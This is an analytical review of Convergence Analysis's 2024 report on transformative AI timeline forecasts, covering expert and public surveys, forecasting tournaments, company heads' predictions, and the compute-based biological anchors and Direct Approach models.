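# Convergence Analysis's 2024 comparison of transformative AI timeline forecasts

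## What the report compared and how

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public have made such forecasts, with dates that differ by decades. In March 2024 Zershaaneh Qureshi collected about two dozen of them in Convergence Analysis' report *Timelines to Transformative AI*. In six parts, she tabulates the forecasts, explains the assumption about computing power behind many of them, analyzes two forecasting models, identifies what the forecasts have in common, reviews reasons to distrust them, and concludes. The report appeared on 25 March on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and a day later on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted discussion of AI risk.

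Transformative AI means AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the recent median predictions she found put it 10 to 40 years away. She advised against relying on any one date, but thought the case for early arrival was strong enough to justify more research and serious preparation.

Convergence Analysis, which published the report, is a think tank concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. It lists the report among its own outputs in its review of 2024, a year in which it had nine staff and a budget of $950,000. Neither the report nor the review mentions any involvement by Rethink Priorities, a separate research organisation. Qureshi was new to the subject, having moved into AI risk in late 2023 after three years in the water industry (Qureshi 2026, *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours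 Podcast*).

Her report is part of the AI Clarity programme, which started from doubts about forecasting. Corin Katzke explained these doubts a month earlier in Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. He noted that AI experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters also usually start from how often similar events have happened before, but there have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI to count. Katzke therefore proposed testing each strategy against several plausible futures instead of "banking on a single predicted future". A planner builds these futures by choosing a few uncertain quantities and giving each a few values. One such quantity is the time left until advanced AI, which the economist Anton Korinek had already given three values: business as usual, arrival in about 20 years, and arrival in about five. Combining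 these with three levels of difficulty for technical safety gives nine scenarios.

This kind of planner only needs to know which dates are plausible enough to include as columns in the grid. Those are much easier to draw from conflicting forecasts than a single best-guess date. In its May 2024 research agenda, Convergence Analysis prioritized arrival within about ten years, reasoning that society would then have the least time to prepare. Qureshi's follow-up, *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (Convergence Analysis, 2025), covers that case.

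### Transformative AI as the yardstick

Qureshi defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI capable of transforming society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Her colleagues Justin Bullock and Elliot Mckernon had defended the term in a companion post for Convergence Analysis, *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*. The usual alternative is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people across most kinds of mental work. AGI is defined by a system's abilities, but Bullock and Mckernon wanted a milestone defined by the effect on society, whatever kind of system produced it. They give examples that don't require AGI, including a narrow AI that makes energy abundant, a dictatorship that uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself, and a malicious actor who uses AI to design a deadly virus.

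The two posts define TAI slightly differently, though. For Bullock and Mckernon, TAI is AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes", so a model that has not left the laboratory does not yet count. Qureshi counts a model as TAI once it could take over most paid work, even if its developers never release it, and holds that the transformation comes only with wide adoption. Bullock and Mckernon also separate the date of development from the date of transformation, but they think the gap may be short because people have adopted each new technology faster than the last. And if TAI comes as autonomous agents, the pace may depend more on the agents' goals and abilities than on how quickly customers buy.

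Counting transformative AI as having arrived once it exists in the laboratory makes the forecasts hard to check. A forecast can come true while the employment figures hardly move, and outsiders cannot directly observe whether a system "could transform society". There is also no agreed test, and two thresholds that Bullock and Mckernon cite could be reached years apart. The researcher Ben Garfinkel looks for near-complete automation of tasks, while a team at Google DeepMind suggests that rapid social change may begin once a general system outperforms half of skilled adults.

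Very few people forecast TAI by that name, and only four entries in Qureshi's table do. The others forecast AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence or AI that can do some percentage of human tasks. She includes them all because she thinks reaching any of these would mean that TAI had already arrived or was very near. That seems right, but TAI could also come well before AGI if narrow systems can transform society, as her colleagues hold. A table made mostly of AGI forecasts would then tend to give dates too late for TAI, and she doesn't correct for this.

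### Choosing the sources

The AI Clarity team made an initial list of sources, and Qureshi added to it as she read, within the time she had. She did not aim for a complete review. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out one omission, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with many superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on forecasting questions, mostly short-term ones). Samotsvety's dates were earlier than those of the superforecasters in her table. Qureshi replied that she had not known of them.

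Another commenter asked how Qureshi had picked the individuals. The commenter found it odd to see the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks human-level AI is at least a century away, next to leading AI researchers. The commenter also suspected a tilt towards names familiar to effective altruists, who like to put numbers on things, while sceptics seldom do. Qureshi replied under Convergence Analysis's post that she had listed well-known people, searched for any date each had given in recent years, found that many had given none, and then looked for gaps. The sample leaned heavily towards early dates, which she attributed to being new to the field, since newcomers first hear of the people most worried about AI arriving soon. She then looked for sceptics, and chose Hanson partly because he had offered a rough number. She added that she gave such personal views less weight than a large survey or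 a model, and had included them to show the range of opinion.

The sample leans towards early forecasts even with one sceptic added. Qureshi places ten individuals among those who take early arrival seriously, all of whom give a number of years. She names three sceptics: Hanson, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun and Mitchell have argued at length against early dates but decline to offer their own, so their entries read "distant (unspecified)" and cannot be included in an average, median or range. Some early forecasts are also left out of the calculations, because the forecasters called a date possible without saying how likely it was. Still, counting rows gives a poor estimate of how opinion divides.

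The remaining entries come from groups and models:

- Surveys of experts. The largest is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the organisation AI Impacts. Qureshi also uses the AI Impacts survey of 2022, surveys by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019), and an older one by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.
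- Surveys of the public, one American (by the Sentience Institute) and one British (by the polling firm Public First).
- A forecasting tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for the same events.
- Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.
- Two quantitative models, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" and the "Direct Approach" of the research group Epoch, both of which work from computing power.

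Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to their survey, and 170 replied, 72 of them attendees of two conferences on AGI and its risks. Qureshi mistakenly gives the number of expert participants as 550.

### Why the rows do not line up

Qureshi warns that the forecasts in her table are not directly comparable, and gives five reasons. The most obvious is that the forecasters were predicting different things.

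| Source | What has to arrive |
|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | AI does 99% of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical human |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI does 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human |
| Müller and Bostrom | AI carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
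| Forecasting tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists |

Other things being equal, a stricter milestone should get a later date. Müller and Bostrom and Grace and colleagues both call their milestone "high-level machine intelligence", but the shared name can mislead. Müller and Bostrom's milestone is AI that can do most professions about as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than Grace and colleagues' milestone of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Qureshi gives both definitions in the table, but in her text she compares the two surveys' dates as forecasts of the same thing.

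A forecast date can also refer to either development or deployment. AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Qureshi suspects that some pictured machines already at work when asked about automating labour. People who give dates in interviews often don't make clear which they mean.

The forecasts also differed in the form of their answers. Tournament participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, while Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Comparing the two requires fitting a curve to each set of answers and reading off the missing points, as Epoch AI did for its 2023 literature review. Qureshi did not do this. Curve-fitting would not remove the whole difficulty, because the form of the question changes the answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024)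 analysed the raw data from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half the respondents named years and the other half gave probabilities. The median respondent asked for a year said high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40.

Some forecasters give no probability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought in 2023 that AGI could come in four or five years. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was 90% confident that human-level AI would take between five and 20 years. Altman's "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% one, so his forecast cannot be compared directly with Bengio's.

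The last obstacle is aggregation, which turns many answers into one. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year from 2012 to 5000. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The mean was 41 years later because nobody could answer earlier than 2012, while some gave dates centuries away. Changing one answer from 2100 to 3000 would raise the mean by more than five years and leave the median unchanged. The medians and means also exclude respondents who ticked "never", who numbered seven at the 50% level and 28, about one in six, at the 90% level. If Müller and Bostrom had ranked "never" after every year, the medians would have stayed the same or moved later, and the means could not have been calculated.

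Medians give earlier dates than means when the answers being averaged are dates. Grace and colleagues, however, averaged probabilities. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and took the mean of all the curves for each year. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, no single answer can dominate the mean. When most respondents give probabilities near zero, a minority who think early arrival is likely raise the mean above the median, so the mean can give the earlier date. The raw answers that Adamczewski reports for high-level machine intelligence show both effects.

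| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 1,310 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |

The mean of the forecast dates is implausibly late, while the mean of the probabilities makes arrival look sooner, at least over these 40 years. Qureshi labels both kinds of result "aggregate prediction" and explains the methods in footnotes, so someone who reads only the table will miss the difference.

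### The median prediction

To generalize across the table, Qureshi used one number per forecast, which she calls the median prediction. When each respondent named a single date, it is the middle answer. When a person, group or model gave probabilities, it is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. She does not count forecasts that provide neither.

The label covers two different quantities. The British public's median of 2030–2039 is the middle response in a group, and it doesn't show how sure any respondent was. Cotra's 2040 is the year by which she thought TAI was as likely as not to have arrived. This difference may not matter much for a rough comparison of dates. Reducing each forecast to its midpoint is a bigger problem because it leaves out the other probabilities. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker and writer on AI risk, gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which puts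 him near the far end of Qureshi's 40-year range. He also gave it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 12 years after Qureshi wrote, and that number would matter more to someone planning for early arrival.

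## Forecasts from surveys, tournaments and individuals

The dates that Convergence Analysis collected range from 2025 to beyond 2119. The table below lists the main ones with their milestones. It includes forecasts from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI does every task | 50% by 2047 |
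| AI Impacts' previous survey | 2022 | AI does every task | 50% by 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 50% by 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions | 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | February 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2041 |
| Metaculus users | February 2024 | AGI | 50% by 2031 |
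| US public (Sentience Institute) | 2023 | AGI | Median answer 2025 |
| UK public (Public First) | 2023 | AGI | Median answer 2030–2039 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | TAI | 50% by 2060 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | TAI | 50% by 2040 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI | 5–20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | AGI | Possibly 20 years or less |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Human-level AI | About 50% in 2–3 years |
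| Sam Altman | 2023 | AGI | Possibly 4–5 years |
| Robin Hanson | 2019 | Human-level AI | More than a century |

A few of these rows are less reliable than they look. AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from 1,714 answers, since only some of the 2,778 participants received that question. Müller and Bostrom summarised their result more loosely, as an even chance around 2040 to 2050. The American public's answers are hard to take literally, because the median respondent expected AGI in 2025 but both human-level AI and superintelligence in 2028. Researchers generally use "AGI" for something close to human level, so many of the 1,099 respondents probably had no fixed definition of the term in mind.

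### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked about two milestones that sound almost identical, but the forecast dates were decades apart. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the every-task milestone in the table. The other is full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached once machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should have FAOL already or be close to it, as Grace and colleagues point out. Yet the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, and in 2016 the gap also exceeded 60 years.

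Qureshi calls the discrepancy odd. She gives the FAOL dates little weight, partly because she suspects that the word "automation" made some respondents picture machines already in use. She adds that HLMI would itself count as TAI, so anyone who regards FAOL as a higher bar may be forecasting something that happens after TAI arrives.

The misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", though AI Impacts had asked respondents to ignore deployment. If specialists can read the question that way, hurried respondents can too. But this doesn't show how many did, and other differences in the questionnaire might explain part of the gap. Respondents who got the FAOL question had first estimated when AI could take over specific occupations,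 which may have drawn their attention to the hardest jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Qureshi's argument that FAOL lies beyond TAI seems weaker. If FAOL and HLMI describe nearly the same machines, a late date for FAOL is also evidence for a late date for HLMI. Someone who doubts that any machine could do a surgeon's job before 2100 should also doubt that machines could do every task by then.

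In his December 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while the reanalysis gives full automation about a 20% chance by that year. Pooling accounts for only part of the 26-year difference, because he also takes the median of the respondents' curves where Grace and colleagues took the mean. He has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in his use of the median.

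The FAOL respondents also disagreed deeply, which a pooled date does not show. Adamczewski found that one large group put the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while another put it near certainty. Answers again depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked when FAOL would reach a 50% chance gave a median of 70 years, while those asked for its probability within 50 years gave a median of 10%.

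The choice between the two wordings also affects the early dates, which Convergence Analysis most wanted to plan for. The method of Grace and colleagues gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051. There is some reason to give FAOL less weight, but not enough to nearly ignore it. Qureshi's practice is the usual one, however. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

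### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 people worked in teams on questions about global catastrophes, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with the institute, reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Qureshi reverses the two numbers. The sample for the AGI question was far smaller, with about 30 superforecasters and only five AI specialists.

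These forecasters gave the probability that "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the organisers used Bostrom's judgement instead. Forecasters therefore had to estimate both when AGI would arrive and how readily Bostrom would recognise it.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. The hope is that careful forecasters will tend towards the best-supported answer, so predicting their answers takes much the same work as predicting the event. But reciprocal scoring can also reward people for staying close to the consensus.

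| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

On the question that used Bostrom's opinion, the superforecasters' median was somewhere between 2050 and 2100. On a separate question that used a list of tests, their median for "advanced AI" was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts.

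Their answers to a follow-up survey suggest that none of these numbers is very firm. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, while linear interpolation between the group's tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a chance above 40%. The follow-up offered no prizes for accuracy. It also defined AGI differently, as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or a comparably deep economic change, so the gap might reflect a real difference between the questions.

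The answers about economic growth that Hadshar reports from the same survey are harder to excuse. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The AI experts gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Both pairs are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

Qureshi declines to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have an excellent record on questions that resolve within a few years, but the institute itself says they have none over long horizons, and forecasting AI may require special knowledge. She also thinks the choice matters less than it seems, since even the superforecasters expect AGI this century. They do, but someone planning for the next decade has to choose between a 1% and a 9% chance of AGI by 2030, which could justify quite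 different levels of preparation.

The reader who told Qureshi about Samotsvety disputed the premise that superforecasters are sceptical of early dates. Many of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters, and the group put AGI by 2030 at 31%, more than three times the AI experts' figure. The forecasts are not directly comparable, because Samotsvety's dates from January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, while the tournament closed in October 2022. The group also used a different definition of AGI, a system that could pass for a highly able human under determined questioning. The objection still holds, because the views of about 30 superforecasters in October 2022 are a narrow basis for a claim about superforecasters in general.

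The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's other questions that have since resolved. Forecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more than the other participants. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

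| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how fast carbon capture would grow, and the experts' errors were larger. Superforecasters may expect less change in any technology, which would help them in slow fields and hurt them in AI. Accuracy on these questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose date for AGI is right.

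By 2026 the order had reversed, with superforecasters expecting AGI slightly earlier than experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reports a spring survey of the institute's standing panel. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median respondent in each group thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

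Those two dates make AGI look sooner than the experts expect, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and by 2065 from 75% to 60%. The experts' date for an even chance is therefore probably in the later 2050s. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though the panel's milestone leaves out physical work.

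The reversal doesn't prove that the sceptics of 2022 changed their minds, since both the people and the question were different. But the Forecasting Research Institute also had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's likely importance by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is "technology of the century". The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far but still expected slightly less impact. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

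Answers to the panel's AGI question, like answers to the Bostrom question, are forecasts of someone's opinion. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, objected that the institute had presented predictions about panellists' votes on another question as ordinary probabilities, and the institute reworded the result.

### Company heads and sceptics

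The earliest expert dates in Qureshi's table come from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. They include Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said in 2023 that AI would be "fairly competitive" with humans within five years. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, criticised Huang's forecast and suggested that technology companies emphasise early dates out of self-interest.

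Qureshi agrees that company heads may have financial reasons to exaggerate, but she replies that they have also committed their firms to building AGI, so their dates are, in a sense, targets too. The dates are informative in one way, since a firm that aims for 2028 will spend and hire accordingly. But people often miss targets, usually by being late, so a target is a poor guide to the middle of the range. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't prove a forecast wrong, and the better test is how such forecasts have turned out.

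Two recent attempts at that test appear to disagree. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal.

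Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, judges the company heads' forecasts more favourably. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with events. He finds that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd says that what company leaders expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

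Both verdicts can be right, because a prediction that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger but nearly correct by Todd's standard. The ledger's sample is tiny and consists of deliberately loud claims. Todd's rule is based on forecasts about the near future, so it may not apply to a 2023 claim about human-level AI.

By December 2026, only a few of the forecast dates for advanced AI itself have passed. The American public's date was 2025, and Metaculus users had once expected a "weakly general" AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Amodei's two to three years have also passed, but he gave 50-50 odds, so the forecast was equally compatible with either outcome. Altman's and Huang's dates fall in 2027 and 2028, and Bengio's range begins in 2028.

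Whether the expired forecasts came true depends on the definition used. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd notes that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 had not expected that sort of result until about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. One could therefore say that Amodei's human-level AI arrived on time in mathematics. But Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far, and the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The lack of economic effects does not show whether TAI has arrived under Qureshi's laboratory-based definition.

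A fixed list of tests avoids such arguments but can exclude capable systems. For "advanced AI", the organisers of the 2022 tournament required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview coding problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. A model that produced new mathematics could still fail to qualify because nobody had trained it on the game. Hadshar describes the criteria for Metaculus's question about weakly general AI as less strict, but that question was still open in mid-2026, when the Metaculus estimate was September 2027.

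Metaculus users' forecast for the stricter milestone, a general AI system, has moved in both directions since Qureshi wrote. On the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), their estimate was 2031 in February 2024, June 2033 by the end of October 2025, and November 2030 by mid-2026. The latest estimate is 15 April 2030. That is only about a year earlier than the date in Qureshi's table, but the expected wait has halved, from about seven years to less than three and a half.

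## The two models that forecast from computing power

Convergence Analysis also covered two forecasts that come from explicit calculations. A reader can find the assumption that produces a date and change it, which isn't possible with the average of a thousand survey answers. Ajeya Cotra built the first, known as biological anchors, in 2020 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI published the second, the Direct Approach, in 2023.

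### From computing power to a date

Both models rely on the scaling hypothesis, which Qureshi defines as the assumption that neural networks will become arbitrarily powerful, mainly through more computing power ("compute"). Her evidence is that OpenAI kept the design largely the same from GPT-2 to GPT-4 but used far more compute each time, and got much more capable models. Supporters agree that data and algorithms matter too, but differ on how much. Sceptics expect further scaling to become impossible or too expensive, so they think TAI will require a new approach and usually forecast later dates.

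Both models rely on only a weaker form of the hypothesis, that some amount of compute developers can eventually afford would produce TAI with roughly current methods. Each model estimates the compute required to train TAI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It also estimates the compute available to developers each year, which depends on how much they spend and how many operations a dollar buys. The forecast date is the year when the available compute reaches the required compute.

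Algorithmic progress brings that year closer, because better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. A forecaster can either lower the requirement each year or hold it fixed and count the savings as extra compute. The second approach produces a measure called "effective compute", which doubles if methods become twice as efficient while the hardware stays the same.

### Biological anchors

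The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a machine equivalent. Because it isn't obvious which biological quantity to compare with a training run, she chose six and gave each a probability.

Three of the six, the neural network anchors, start from the brain's speed, which she puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that a machine would need ten times as much, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Training compute then follows from a formula:

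training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs, where K and α come from earlier machine-learning results. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is immediate when learning to predict the next word but may take years when learning to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and used three versions, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

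The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes between birth and age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm, assumed that 10²¹ were alive at any time, and arrived at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

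| Anchor | Weight | Median in Cotra's draft (FLOP) | Figure in Qureshi's table (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³³ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 10³⁶ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |
| More than evolution | 10% | No estimate | Not listed |

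The weights in Qureshi's table add up to 90%, and she doesn't explain the missing 10%. Cotra gave it to the possibility that TAI would need even more compute than the evolution anchor, given 2020 methods. She assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive this century, so her model cannot give TAI more than a 90% chance by 2100, however fast spending grows. Cotra thought 25% was a defensible weight for this possibility, but 50% was not.

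Qureshi's compute figures match those in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, which she credits for part of her explanation. Five of the six are lower than the medians in Cotra's draft. The gap is largest for the lifetime anchor, where Qureshi's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is only Cotra's starting point. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that they would have trained a transformative model if those amounts were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸. Google's PaLM model had already used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, so Qureshi's table makes the lifetime anchor look refuted when it was not.

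Cotra used three trends, summarised by Epoch AI, to project when developers could afford these amounts. Algorithmic progress halves the required compute every two to three years. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combined with the weighted anchors, these trends give a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux" when she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and by 2022 her personal median had moved to 2040.

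### Yudkowsky's objection

Biologists don't know how much the brain computes, let alone how much evolution did, but better measurements could in principle fix that. Qureshi relays a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that machines consume energy very differently from human bodies and may also use compute very differently from human brains. If so, the brain's total can't be used to estimate a machine's. Alexander compares this to planes, which fly without flapping their wings.

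Qureshi accepts that a forecaster can account for differences of degree by assuming faster algorithmic progress. If machines turn out to need a thousandth of the brain's computation, the forecaster can divide the requirement by a thousand. But Yudkowsky had in mind a different kind of algorithm, which might appear at any time and would not continue the old trend. Qureshi interprets this as a sudden jump in efficiency that no smooth curve could approximate. She notes that the objection would then apply to any quantitative model of AI development, whether or not it uses biology. The Direct Approach avoids the comparison with brains, but it is just as exposed to a sudden jump.

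### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much training compute a language model needs to write long texts that an expert can't tell from a person's. Their premise is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an AI could write new scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from real ones, it could presumably do the thinking behind them.

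They measure this by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a judge must read to be 90% sure who wrote a text. A scaling law gives them the number. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their "loss" measures how badly they do so. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted this formula to experimental results in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because human writing is partly unpredictable. More compute allows a larger N and D, which shrinks the other two terms. Their sum is the excess loss, which equals the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the human and the model each were to write every token.

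Suppose the excess loss is 0.1 nats per token, a nat being a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The judge starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure, which means odds of nine to one. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so the judge needs about 22 tokens. (Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula gives an average of about 18, because it allows for judges who become 90% sure of the wrong answer.)

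Human readers miss most of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people learn more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown factor". A judge who is 50 times slower needs about 1,100 tokens.

Qureshi reverses this step, writing that the scaling law gives the number of tokens a flawed human judge needs and that the slowdown factor converts it to the number for an ideal judge. In Barnett and Besiroglu's paper, the law gives the ideal judge's number, and the slowdown factor raises it to get the human's. This affects the forecast because a judge who needs more tokens is easier to fool. A larger slowdown therefore lowers the compute that TAI requires in the paper, but would raise it in Qureshi's version.

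The paper averaged guesses from Epoch's staff for both the slowdown and the length of text that matters. The 15th to 85th percentile range was about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for the length. With values near the middle of both ranges, a judge who is 50 times slower would have to read about 21,000 tokens to detect a model. This judge detects the model in the example after 1,100 tokens, so that model would have to cut its excess loss about 19-fold.

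The exponents α and β are both about 0.3, so excess loss falls roughly with the 0.15 power of compute, and cutting it tenfold takes several million times as much compute. The range for text length alone spreads the required compute over about 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the range for the slowdown spreads it over nearly ten. Forecasting without biology has therefore not made the requirement much more certain. The advantage is that researchers could measure some of these quantities. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90% sure of its source. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go, where the compute that developers actually needed is known.

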